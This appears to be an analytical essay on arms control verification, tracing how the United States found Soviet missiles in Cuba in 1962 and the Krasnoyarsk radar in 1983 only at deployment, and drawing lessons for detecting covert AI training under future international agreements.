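# Arms control violations found at deployment after production was missed, and what they imply for detecting covert AI

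## What can be seen while a weapon is made and when it is deployed

In arms control verification, one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement to limit its weapons. This is much easier at some points in a weapons programme than at others, because scientists and workers design and build a weapon indoors but must later put it where it can be used, often in the open. Twice during the Cold War, the United States discovered a Soviet project only when it was being installed or built on site. It found nuclear missiles at their launch sites in Cuba in 1962, and in 1983 it found a huge radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk that had been under construction for years. Iraq's secret weapons programmes before 1991 fit this pattern less well, because it took a war, inspectors and a defector to expose them, and Iraq never finished a nuclear weapon.

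If a state hides the production of a weapon, will other states notice its deployment early enough to respond? Production covers the research, making and transport of a weapon before anyone puts it in place, and deployment means putting it where it can be used. States that miss the production stage have a second chance to detect the weapon at deployment. How useful that second chance is now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well as for missiles, because governments may one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models. A state that missed a rival's secret training run would then have to hope to notice the model in use.

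"Early enough" has a fairly settled meaning in arms control. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) explained that American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch small violations that called for a political response. Woolf found that the two standards were much the same in practice. Both depend on warning time, the period between detection and the moment the violator can use what it built. A weapon may be ready for use weeks or years after its site becomes visible. Officials also need some of that time to decide what the evidence means before they can act on it, a decision Woolf describes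 as more political than technical.

### From design to readiness

Observers have roughly three ways to follow a weapons programme. National technical means are a state's own satellites, aircraft and other sensors, which it uses without the other side's cooperation, whether or not there is a treaty. Inspectors go inside facilities, normally with the host's consent. Informants, who may be spies, defectors or bystanders, can report what sensors and inspectors would miss.

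Satellites are almost useless at the design stage, because a team designing a warhead or a guidance system looks like any other group of office workers. An insider or an unusual equipment purchase is most likely to expose the work. The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, did not ban research because neither side could easily have checked compliance. The United States interpreted the treaty's limits on "development" as starting when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing.

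Testing a missile is harder to hide than making one, because the missile has to fly. Harold Brown, then US defense secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon system needs 20 to 30 tests before it can be considered reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to assess the missile. Lowenthal (1982) pointed out in *The START Proposal* that a missile already in the arsenal has been through its tests and flies only occasionally afterwards. Flight tests therefore expose a new type of missile far better than they expose extra copies of an old one. The missiles the Soviet Union sent to Cuba were existing types.

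Lowenthal noted that an outside observer of a missile factory can detect raw materials arriving and work shifts changing, but cannot establish what the plant is making without seeing the product leave or having a person inside.

Nuclear weapons programs can be detected earlier, when a state acquires the material for a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in making a bomb, with design and assembly relatively simple. These materials are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) built its safeguards around them, to check that declared nuclear material is not going into weapons. A government reports its material and the facilities that handle it, and inspectors compare the report with their own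 measurements, backed by seals and cameras.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that comprehensive safeguards agreements require governments to report their entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and empower the International Atomic Energy Agency to detect undeclared activities. But before 1991, the system concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). Routine inspections could entirely miss a facility that a state was required to report but did not. For leads on such sites, the agency depended heavily on tips that national intelligence services chose to share. Baker's review of the record finds that the older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although the states concerned gave up the programmes, or others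 discovered them, before any produced a nuclear weapon.

Transport takes the finished weapon out of the factory, but only briefly, and usually inside a crate, a covered railway wagon or the hold of a ship. A satellite can photograph it only if it passes overhead at the right time, so a dock worker or a farmer beside the road may have a better chance of noticing it. Lowenthal raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would make extra missiles close to their launch sites to avoid detection on the way, which suggests that American analysts counted on transport as a chance to detect missiles, even though it was a poor one.

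Weapons become easier to detect during installation, when crews clear ground, lay roads and pour concrete at a fixed site that aircraft or satellites can photograph repeatedly. *The technology of verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that by 1961 American satellites could cover large areas of the Soviet Union in enough detail to pick out missile silos. Dispersed, camouflaged or mobile weapons are harder to detect. Woolf points out that building or altering facilities to hide forces adds to the cost of a violation and may lower the violator's confidence that the weapons will work.

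A weapon's readiness is harder to photograph than the weapon itself. A picture of a launcher does not show whether a warhead is stored nearby or whether the crew can fire. Lowenthal wrote that once a missile is in its silo, only physical inspection gives a sure count of its warheads. Baker notes that arms controllers often use "deployed" to mean "ready to be launched". The looser sense, putting a weapon where it can be used, is more helpful for thinking about detection because it allows for a period when the weapon is visible but does not yet work.

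### Why the early treaties counted launchers

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement known as SALT I, the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The interim agreement froze the construction of new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, but it did not limit how many missiles either side could make and store.

The two agreements limited launchers but not missiles or warheads, a choice Lowenthal described as partly a reflection of what the two sides could monitor. Neither agreement let inspectors onto the other side's territory, so both relied wholly on national technical means. A satellite can photograph a silo month after month because it is large and fixed in place, but a spare missile can be stored in any shed long enough to hold it.

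The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. Woolf observes that they never specified which activities would impede it. They did agree that they could keep their existing construction and assembly practices, so weapons could still be built under factory roofs.

There was also a military reason. Mayhew and colleagues explain that negotiators worried most about a surprise first strike, and a weapon in storage could not be used in one. The weapons that were easiest to see were therefore also the ones that mattered most at that moment. This holds only as long as stored weapons take a long time to make ready.

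Lowenthal was already worried in 1982 that if a treaty cut the number of missiles but left the empty silos standing, the Soviet Union could secretly refill them. Two Soviet missile types left their silos reusable after launch, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how fast crews could reload them. He feared break-out, in which one side secretly accumulates enough extra weapons to upset the balance. Deep cuts increase this danger because a hidden stock of a given size matters more against a small arsenal.

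Later treaties also monitored production. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each country kept monitors permanently stationed outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended this to plants that assembled mobile intercontinental missiles, which have no fixed silos for satellites to count. So the reliance on deployment in 1972 largely reflected what Moscow and Washington would then accept, and they adopted closer monitoring once they could agree on it. Even so, when Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate, he based his argument on detecting deployment. He had high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force for long without the United States seeing some sign of it.

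### Radars and the long-lead item

The ABM Treaty applied the same thinking to the time needed to build a defence. A missile defence of that era needed interceptor missiles, launchers to fire them and radars to guide them. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, took years to build. They were what defence planners call the long-lead item, the part of a weapon system that takes longest to build and so gives the earliest warning. If one side began building many such radars across its territory, the other would have years to react before a nationwide defence existed.

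Negotiators could not ban large radars, because both countries needed them to warn of an attack. Instead, the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. A radar placed there sees incoming missiles but covers little of the country behind it, so it is poorly suited to guiding interceptors that defend the interior. It is also easier for an enemy to attack. The treaty made an exception for radars that track objects in space or help to verify agreements. Satellites can show where a radar stands and which way it faces, but not what its owner intends to use it for, so the exception left room for disputes about a radar's purpose.

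Once the large radars for a territorial defence were up, little warning might remain. In a report of late 1988, included in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant*, the Pentagon called large phased-array radars the "long lead-time element" of such a defence. It estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy the first sites of one newer defence system about two months after breaking ground. By late 1988 the Soviet Union had nine new large radars built or under construction outside Moscow, eight of them legal. The Pentagon was arguing for a response to Krasnoyarsk, and acknowledged that American intelligence agencies disagreed over whether the Soviet Union would deploy a widespread defence that relied on those radars. The short deployment time did not depend on Soviet intentions, though, and an observer who misses the slow component, or sees it and does nothing,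 may have only weeks once the fast ones appear.

The part of a missile defence that takes longest to build is built outdoors, during deployment. For a nuclear weapon, the slow part is producing the uranium or plutonium, which a state can do inside an ordinary-looking building long before it has anything to deploy. This helps explain why finding the Krasnoyarsk radar at deployment still left years to respond, and why waiting for deployment would have been a bad plan in Iraq.

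### The legal position in each case

No treaty forbade the Soviet Union from stationing nuclear missiles in Cuba with the Cuban government's consent, but Soviet officials had assured the United States, publicly and privately, that the arms they were sending were defensive. In October 1962, the Americans uncovered a deception about a lawful deployment.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a treaty violation. It stood deep inside the Soviet Union and did not face outward across a nearby border, so it would have been legal only if it was for space tracking, as the Soviet government claimed, or for verification. The United States judged that its main purpose was to detect and track ballistic missiles, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

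Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bound it not to make nuclear weapons, and its agreement with the IAEA applied safeguards to all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Its obligations on biological weapons were less clear. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 11 May 1972 but ratified it only on 19 June 1991, some weeks after the UN Security Council invited it to do so in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq was therefore only a signatory throughout its offensive biological programme, which NTI's *Iraq Biological Overview* dates to the years after 1985. Under international law, it was expected not to defeat the convention's purpose, but the convention's detailed terms did not yet bind it.

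### AI training and use

An AI model that writes text or computer code begins with training. A developer runs vast amounts of data through specialised chips, often many thousands of them for weeks or months, while a program gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers, called weights, make up the trained model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Training a model corresponds to producing a weapon, and running the model for a purpose, in public or in secret, corresponds to deploying it. A covert project is AI development or use that a state hides in breach of an agreement. Baker's proposals for checking such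 agreements concentrate on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because verification seems most feasible there. But the chips that train a model can also run it, so a state may be able to go from production to deployment without constructing any new buildings, and a copy of the weights can be carried out of the data centre on a hard drive.

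## Cuba, 1962: missiles found at their launch sites

On 15 October 1962, photo interpreters in Washington found Soviet medium-range missiles in pictures of an area near San Cristóbal, about 60 miles west of Havana. The missiles had a range of 1,020 nautical miles and could carry nuclear warheads to the south-eastern United States. They had been in the area for about four weeks. American intelligence already knew this type of missile but had not recognised any of them in time as they travelled from the Black Sea to Cuba. Before these pictures were taken, no American aircraft had photographed the area since August.

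### The voyage

Soviet leaders must have decided on the deployment by the spring of 1962. A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) review written a month after the discovery, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), found only one trace of the preparations. On 11 April the Americans had intercepted a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at a Soviet missile test range. Analysts thought the message too slight to report.

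Ships began arriving in Cuba at the end of July, far too many to hide. On 9 August the CIA told President Kennedy that about 32 vessels were involved and that at least half were probably carrying arms. Analysts had noticed that the ships behaved like those that had taken weapons to other countries, with even tighter security than usual. But the number of ships did not show what they carried, and as late as 29 August the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought the traffic probably reflected planned growth in trade.

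The missiles travelled below deck. According to the CIA's *Cuba 1962* (1964), a staff study that reconstructed the operation, only three classes of Soviet freighter could carry a medium-range missile in the hold. Such ships docked in Cuba six times with unknown cargoes between early September and mid-October, and most of those voyages must have brought missiles. Aerial photographs could show that a ship was riding high in the water, which suggested that it carried military equipment but didn't reveal what kind. Soviet bombers came in crates on deck. The US Navy photographed one of the ships carrying them in late September, and the CIA could clearly identify the crates when it received the pictures about two weeks later.

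Secrecy continued on land. *Prelude to Crisis*, a collection of CIA documents, includes a refugee's second-hand account of Soviet personnel unloading ships in Havana while Cuban dockworkers had to stay away from the piers. Convoys drove to the sites at night. Reports from the countryside described farmers being evicted from land where launch sites later appeared.

Soviet officials repeated that the arms were defensive and drew attention towards Berlin, hinting at a confrontation there after the American elections in November. Their story about Cuba was better cover because it was partly true. Soviet troops were building sites across the island for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile. An informant who saw long objects under canvas, or a closed-off building site, might well have seen part of this air defence. Lehman compared its effect on the analysts to a smokescreen.

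### Two flights that came too early

The CIA had been flying the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, over Cuba twice a month. The 5 August flight was just too early to detect the build-up. Bad weather then delayed the next flight for three weeks, until 29 August. That flight found SA-2 sites across the western half of the island, and another on 5 September found three more in the centre.

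Neither flight showed a ballistic missile site, because there was almost nothing to see. The CIA staff re-examined the film after the crisis, knowing where to look, and found no identifiable work at any of the six medium-range sites. The film showed a few vehicles and some building material at Guanajay, where Soviet crews later built launch pads for larger missiles with a range of 2,200 nautical miles. Soviet units probably began preparing the medium-range sites only days after the flights.

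The flights found no ballistic missiles in the areas where they were about to arrive, so officials felt no hurry to photograph those areas again. The flights also revealed SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, the type that had brought down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960.

### The restrictions of 10 September

Two incidents elsewhere made officials more nervous. On 30 August a U-2 strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and about ten days later another, flown by a Taiwan-based pilot, disappeared over mainland China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not want a third incident while he was negotiating over Berlin. He also feared that losing an aircraft over Cuba would weaken the American claim to a right to fly in international airspace along the island's coast.

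At a White House meeting on 10 September, the CIA proposed long flights over the parts of Cuba that the previous two missions had not covered. Rusk objected, and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, supported him. They settled on four shorter flights. Two would stay over international waters, and two would make quick passes over eastern Cuba and the Isle of Pines, off the south coast. All four had to avoid known SA-2 sites. Kennedy approved the plan the next day.

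*The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) argues that the weather made this decision more damaging than anyone intended. The CIA had few U-2s and did not launch one unless the forecast was for less than 25 percent cloud over most of its targets. Four flights therefore needed four clear days, where a single long flight would have needed only one. A flight on 17 September returned with nothing usable, and the four planned flights did not succeed until 26 and 29 September and 5 and 7 October. Lehman counted bad weather over the target areas on 20 of the 26 days from 12 September to 7 October. A reconnaissance satellite photographed mostly cloud at the end of September.

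None of the four flights could have found the missiles even in perfect weather, because the new routes avoided the SA-2s that Soviet forces had placed around the areas where they were building launch sites.

The missiles arrived while this programme was under way. The freighter *Poltava* docked at Mariel, west of Havana, on 15 or 16 September. A convoy took at least eight missiles to the San Cristóbal area during the night of 17 September. Lehman thought another ship, the *Omsk*, had brought the first large equipment a week earlier, though the CIA's later study was less sure. Both accounts fit American officials' later conclusion that a U-2 might have photographed recognisable missile equipment near San Cristóbal from 17 or 18 September.

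### An estimate that pointed the other way

On 19 September, the day after at least eight missiles reached the San Cristóbal area, the American intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, their joint assessment of the build-up. They concluded that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. They acknowledged that ballistic missiles in Cuba would have military value, but reasoned that Moscow had never stationed such weapons even in its satellite states and would be taking much greater risks than before if it put them in Cuba. According to the summary published as *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, the agencies thought a Soviet submarine base was more likely.

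No report of a missile convoy had reached Washington by then, so the agencies were not ignoring good evidence. Lehman instead criticised them for failing to consider how quickly the Soviet operation was moving and how likely it was that Soviet troops were manning the new installations. They were still thinking of the slow programmes of military aid to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. Even the Indonesian case should have made them cautious, because in August Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols there under nominal Indonesian command.

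Officials also assumed that the Soviet Union would send ballistic missiles only after finishing an air defence that could keep American aircraft away. Soviet forces installed both at the same time, and did not switch on an integrated air defence until 27 October. Anyone who waited for a working air defence before looking for missiles would have started too late.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with the estimate. On 10 September he cabled from France that such expensive defences made little sense unless they were there to hide something, possibly medium-range missiles. He was right about the missiles, but the defences were probably not there to hide them. A Soviet general cited by Holland said that the SA-2s were there to protect the missiles from air attack, and that Soviet commanders could not activate the system earlier because reconnaissance aircraft were not its target.

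Lehman found no evidence that anyone used the estimate to argue against flights. Holland thinks it did more harm, because it confirmed what most officials already believed and made the restrictions harder to challenge. Both views can be right, since officials had no need to cite an assumption they already shared. Sherman Kent, whose board produced the estimate, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that analysts with similar evidence would be liable to make the same sort of mistake again. If he was right, the remedy was to collect better evidence, specifically photographs.

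### Why analysts distrusted reports from the ground

CIA agents and future refugees in Cuba saw the missiles and watched convoys on the roads, but their reports were slow to arrive. Agents mostly had to send messages in secret writing, which took days. Refugees had to decide to leave, find a way out and reach an interrogation centre near Miami. Many of their accounts got to Washington only after 14 October.

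Analysts had good reason to doubt the reports that arrived in time. The CIA had 211 reports from before 1962 of missiles or missile-related activity in Cuba, and every one was false or mistaken. In September 1962 alone, the agency circulated 882 reports on events inside Cuba. Many were about anti-aircraft missiles that were really there, which untrained witnesses could easily confuse with larger missiles.

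The agency dealt with this by barring its analysts, from mid-August, from publishing anything about missile bases under construction until photo interpreters had checked it. The rule was sensible while aircraft were covering the whole island, but after 10 September no flights covered western Cuba, so nobody could confirm a true report from there. Most of the analysts did not know this because secrecy rules kept the flight plans from them. Lehman thought they might well have held reports back from day to day, expecting photographs that no aircraft was going to take.

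A further rule kept unapproved information about offensive weapons out of intelligence publications, partly for fear of leaks before the elections. Lehman concluded that, without this rule, Kennedy might at most have heard about suspicious activity near San Cristóbal slightly more than a week earlier, before there was a photograph to confirm it.

### How the reports directed the aircraft

Even so, a few reports indicated where to send the aircraft. An agent's message dated 7 September described secret and important work in the hills near San Cristóbal, apparently connected with missiles, and gave the boundaries of a closed area. A refugee said he had seen a convoy of very long trailers in Havana on 12 September. He sketched their cargo for his interrogators and later picked out the SS-4, a medium-range missile, from photographs. Another witness saw a convoy carrying large tubes under canvas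 towards San Cristóbal on 17 September, and the CIA received this report on 27 September.

Analysts noticed that the two convoy reports agreed in many details and thought both witnesses might have seen the same missiles. Between 1 and 3 October they prepared a target card asking for photographs of an area bounded by four towns, including San Cristóbal, and a search for SS-4s. The CIA's 1964 study later cast doubt on the refugee's story because he had reported 20 missiles, too many for one ship, and the only suitable ship near Cuba was probably not in Havana. Even if his report was wrong, it helped send the aircraft to the right place. It agreed with other reports that were right, and the analysts needed much less evidence to choose where to photograph than to prove that missiles were there.

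A request for photographs did not produce a flight, because the restrictions still applied. According to Holland, CIA officers asked a colonel in the Defense Intelligence Agency to send the request up his own chain of command, because they feared the White House would distrust anything from the CIA. McCone separately attacked the restrictions on principle. On 4 October he told the officials who oversaw Cuban operations that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for over a month. Five days later they recommended one quick flight over western Cuba, and Kennedy agreed.

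McCone later denied that the flight went to San Cristóbal because anyone suspected missiles there. But according to Lehman's record, the first proposal considered at the 9 October meeting was a U-2 flight over the suspected missile site as soon as the weather allowed. The flight was also meant to test whether the SA-2s would react. The reports explain the aircraft's route, and McCone's campaign largely explains why it could fly over western Cuba at all.

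Cloud kept the U-2 on the ground until 14 October. The pilot, Major Richard Heyser, took 928 photographs in six minutes. His track differed from the planned course but crossed it over San Cristóbal.

### What gave the sites away

The interpreters received the film on the morning of 15 October and announced shortly before four that afternoon that they had found medium-range missiles.

The interpreters had taken much longer to identify an unfamiliar weapon a few weeks earlier. The flight of 29 August had photographed an odd installation at Banes, on the north-east coast. By 6 September analysts suspected a missile site, perhaps for attacking ground targets, but they had never identified anything like it in photographs of the Soviet Union. They established on 14 September that it was for short-range coastal defence missiles, after comparing the pictures with two similar sites elsewhere. Both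 weapons were visible in the photographs, but the interpreters identified the SS-4s faster because they already knew what an SS-4 unit looked like.

Besides photographs, the CIA had fairly detailed information from Soviet documents about how medium-range missile units deployed and how long they took to fire. Each of these units' sites in Cuba had four launch positions. Around them were missile transporters, erectors that raised the missiles upright, long tents for checking and storing missiles, and trailers for fuel and oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. Crews fitted the positions to the local ground, so the spacing varied between sites, and the familiar combination of equipment identified them better than any exact ground plan. The larger missiles needed fixed launch pads, which were more regular in layout and took much longer to build.

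The crews did little to hide any of this before the crisis. The CIA staff found no serious attempt to camouflage even the missiles, although the Soviet government had known how good American aerial photography was since it shot down the U-2 in 1960. The staff inferred that Soviet leaders expected the United States to tolerate the missiles once it found them. Holland's simpler explanation, drawn from a Soviet general's memoir, is that Khrushchev wrongly believed the crews could camouflage them. The general had better access to Soviet planning than the CIA, which was guessing at motives from photographs. But the general's account does not explain why the crews made so little effort to hide the missiles.

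The Americans were lucky that the Soviets had been this careless, and did not expect it to happen again. *National Intelligence Estimate 85–63, June 14* (1963) warned that the Soviet Union had learned a great deal about American intelligence methods from the crisis. It could now better conceal both shipment and deployment, and avoid many of the signs that American intelligence would look for.

### Where the four weeks went

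The flight of 14 October came 26 days after the convoy arrived on 18 September. Republican critics called this break in coverage the "photo gap". A CIA memorandum of February 1963 blamed weather alone for the delay in completing the September flights, while Holland blames the restrictions. The dates suggest that each explanation accounts for about half of the gap.

For the first eight days, cloud would probably have prevented any useful flight, since planners waited until 26 September for acceptable weather over any of their targets. In the 13 days from then until 9 October, the aircraft made four successful flights but did not have permission to fly over San Cristóbal. Kennedy then approved the flight, and the last five days of delay were again due mainly to bad weather. These figures are rough, because the forecasts were often for other parts of the island, and a clear sky over eastern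 Cuba does not prove that San Cristóbal was clear. The flight of 29 September gives the strongest hint that it was, since that flight crossed the Isle of Pines, which is much nearer to the missiles.

Holland's case is weaker because the flights the CIA wanted on 10 September would not have covered San Cristóbal either. They were meant to fill in the parts of central and eastern Cuba that earlier missions had missed, and nobody at the meeting asked to go back to the west. The restrictions did their damage less directly, by turning a job for one or two clear days into one that lasted until 7 October, which delayed the question of where to fly next. They also broke the earlier routine of two flights a month, each crossing the whole island and back.

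If that routine had continued, a U-2 would probably have crossed western Cuba on one of the clear days between 26 September and 7 October. The restrictions therefore seem to account for one to two and a half weeks of the delay, rather than the whole month.

### How close the missiles were to being ready

The medium-range missiles needed very little construction. In the Soviet Union, a unit with all its people and equipment in place could fire its first four missiles from a roughly prepared site in well under a day. The units in Cuba arrived piecemeal after a long voyage and had to check everything, so they presumably took longer. The CIA's study still concluded that crews at one or more sites could almost certainly have launched some missiles by 14 October, and that crews at all six could have done so by 28 October. This assumes the crews had nuclear warheads, which the Americans never found.

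The force as a whole was further from completion. Seven missiles did not reach one of the San Cristóbal sites until 18 or 19 October. On 27 October trailers were still collecting oxidiser at a port depot, so at least one unit had not yet received its full supply. The CIA estimated that all the medium-range sites would have been complete by about mid-November. The launch pads for the larger missiles would have taken until about mid-December, and those missiles had not yet reached Cuba.

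How much warning the Americans had therefore depends on which missiles one counts. If the warheads were there, the Americans had no warning for the first few missiles. They had about a month for the complete medium-range force and two months for the larger missiles. A state that discovers a deployment too late to prevent a small capability may still have time to prevent a larger one.

Officials in Washington did not realize at once that the missiles were operational. Holland writes that they learned of the missiles before they thought any were operational, which he considers vital because it gave Kennedy time to choose something short of an immediate attack. That time was very short. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), dated 18 October, states that the 16 missiles then visible in western Cuba "must be considered operational now". Crews could launch them within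 18 hours of a decision. The evaluation relied mainly on photographs taken on 14 and 15 October, so the missiles had probably been operational when interpreters first saw them, and it took three days to establish this.

### Would earlier flights have changed the outcome?

Bundy later wrote that the decision to look harder had come in time, though it would have come sooner if officials had listened to McCone. Holland reports that every participant who wrote a memoir, and most historians, similarly concluded that the system basically worked. The historian Raymond Garthoff went further, arguing that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed the situation Kennedy faced.

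Garthoff is probably right in one respect. Kennedy would still have discovered a Soviet deception and wanted the missiles out, and he would have had much the same military and diplomatic means of removing them. Earlier photographs might also have been harder to interpret. The missiles near San Cristóbal were detectable from about 18 September, but Lehman thought that those in central Cuba would have shown up only after 1 October. A flight in late September might have photographed only one group of launchers and left officials arguing over the size of the deployment.

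But three of the ships that probably carried missiles docked after the end of September: the *Krasnograd* on 2 or 3 October, the *Orenburg* between 6 and 8 October, and the *Omsk* on about 16 October. If the U-2 had found the first missiles on 29 September, the United States could have challenged the Soviet Union before those ships unloaded. Cuba would then have had fewer missiles and fewer crews ready to fire, which would have made the crisis less dangerous even if it ended in the same way.

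Holland thinks a later discovery is the more important case to consider, and his argument is stronger here. He suggests that if the first sighting had come a week to ten days later, it would have arrived together with the news that some missiles were ready to launch. Kennedy might then have found restraint harder or, with the elections closer, have had to accept worse terms. The evaluation of 18 October supports Holland in one respect, because it shows that the margin was even narrower than he thought. But it also shows that the government was told missiles were operational while it was still deciding what to do. Kennedy still chose a blockade over an attack, so readiness alone did not force him to act rashly. We cannot know whether he would have been as patient if he had learned everything on the first day.

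The margin depended a good deal on the weather. Cloud delayed the flight over San Cristóbal for several days, until the sky cleared on 14 October. Eleven more days of cloud would have pushed the flight to 25 October. By then, according to the evaluation's forecast, as many as 32 missiles could have been ready to fire.

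## The Krasnoyarsk radar: a building found years after work began

An American satellite first detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, probably two years or more after Soviet builders started work. American officials took much longer to find the radar than the missiles in Cuba, but they then had years to act, rather than days or weeks.

### Where it stood and which way it faced

Article VI of the ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, and the Krasnoyarsk radar met neither requirement. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report, puts it about 760 kilometres north of the nearest border, with Mongolia. Americans named the site after the nearby town of Abalakovo or the city of Krasnoyarsk to the south, while Russian writers usually call it Yeniseysk.

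The antennas faced north-east, away from the Mongolian border and across eastern Siberia. They could have detected missiles coming from that direction, but later than a radar on the coast. A secret American report on Soviet treaty violations, described in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), estimated that a site on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes of warning.

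### When work began

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan for a new generation of early-warning radars, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. An earlier draft, from 1976 and 1977, had proposed putting the new equipment at four sites that already had older radars or were about to get them. The inland site near Krasnoyarsk was apparently added later. American analysts came close to the right date without seeing any of the Soviet documents. *Soviet Radar Site*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times article, reports their conclusion that planning must have started at least five years before the discovery, or by mid-1978.

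The start of construction is harder to date, because the Americans had no picture of the ground being cleared. The interpreters estimated the radar's age by comparing it with similar radars whose construction they had followed. The Krasnoyarsk radar had two buildings, a transmitter and a receiver, 840 metres apart. The transmitter was about as far along as one at Pechora, in the north of European Russia, had been after two and a half years of work, and as one at the Sary-Shagan test centre in Kazakhstan had been after two years. This suggested that work had begun in 1981.

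The receiver looked newer than the transmitter. The receiver at Pechora had reached the same stage after 15 to 21 months, and the one at Sary-Shagan after about a year. The interpreters thought that builders had started both halves together and that the receiver had fallen six to twelve months behind, but the builders may equally have started the receiver later.

The Pechora comparison is also open to doubt. The interpreters' figures imply that work there started in the autumn of 1974, but Podvig, using Russian sources, gives September 1975. If he is right, Pechora's transmitter took only 18 months to reach the stage in question, and the Krasnoyarsk radar could be younger than the interpreters thought. The Sary-Shagan comparison is more reliable because the Americans had seen the first marks on the ground there. It still points to 1981, the best-supported date. Some reference works date the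 building to 1983, but that is the year it was discovered.

Estimates of the finishing date also varied. The interpreters thought the radar could be complete on the outside by 1986. The Los Angeles Times expected it to start working in 1987, and the secret report that Gertz described gave 1988. All these dates were probably too early. Podvig records that the first two radars of this type, at Pechora and at Gabala in Azerbaijan, went into operation in 1984 and 1985, five years behind schedule. A US congressional group that visited the Krasnoyarsk site in 1987 filmed empty interiors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

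### Why satellites missed it for two years

Newspapers gave the radar's height as anything from 10 to 30 storeys, partly because its two buildings were so different in size. The transmitter was 37 metres high, or roughly ten storeys, and the interpreters expected the receiver to reach 86 metres. American satellites could easily have seen either building, since they could, according to the Los Angeles Times, identify an object four feet across.

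The newspaper blamed cloud and the long Arctic night for the late discovery. Cloud did hide the receiver on the day a satellite first recorded the transmitter. Darkness is a weaker explanation, because the site lies at about 58 degrees north, the latitude of northern Scotland, where the sun rises every day of the year. The Americans had also followed the construction at Pechora, which is much further north. Bad weather alone is unlikely to have hidden the Krasnoyarsk site through the summers of 1981 and 1982.

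A more likely reason is that the satellites had not taken a usable picture of the site. The interpreters wrote that the radar was already half built when it was "first imaged". If they had had earlier pictures, they could have gone back through them to find the first clearing of the ground, as the CIA did after the Cuban crisis, instead of guessing the radar's age from other sites. *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation within weeks of the discovery, says that a satellite photographed the radar on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union, which also suggests that nobody had been watching the site.

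The Soviet Union covered more than 22 million square kilometres, and a satellite that photographed one area in detail had to neglect others, so the Americans gave priority to places where they already knew of something important. *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities*, a 1983 CIA survey, shows the results. Near Moscow, which had the only working missile defence in the world, American satellites had photographed ground being cleared for a large new radar at Pushkino by May 1978. Analysts took until July 1980 to work out what the building was for. At Krasnoyarsk they recognised the type of radar almost at once, because so much of it was already standing.

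The Americans had been slow to find a remote radar site before. In July 1974 they found a huge radar transmitter under construction near Komsomolsk, in the Soviet Far East, where work had probably begun in early 1973. Analysts had known since March 1973 about the construction site for the same radar's receiver, only 36 nautical miles away. Construction could therefore go unnoticed for more than a year even near a site that satellites had already photographed.

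Expectations may also have helped delay the discovery. American analysts knew that Soviet early-warning radars left a gap in the north-east. Anyone looking for a radar to close it had good reason to search near the coast, where the treaty allowed one.

### Warning, missile defence or satellites

Soviet officials defended the radar under the treaty's exception for space tracking. The two governments discussed complaints under the treaty in the Standing Consultative Commission. Gertz writes that Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet delegate, told the commission the radar would follow manned spacecraft and help check compliance with agreements on the use of space. His American counterpart, General Richard Ellis, replied that a radar in that place, facing that way, could not observe Soviet spacecraft being launched, entering orbit or landing.

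The antennas also looked unsuited to the job. The table lists the upward tilt that the interpreters measured for several Soviet antennas, along with the wavelengths that Podvig gives for each type.

| Radar | Main job | Tilt | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Disputed | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Pechora and Gabala | Early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
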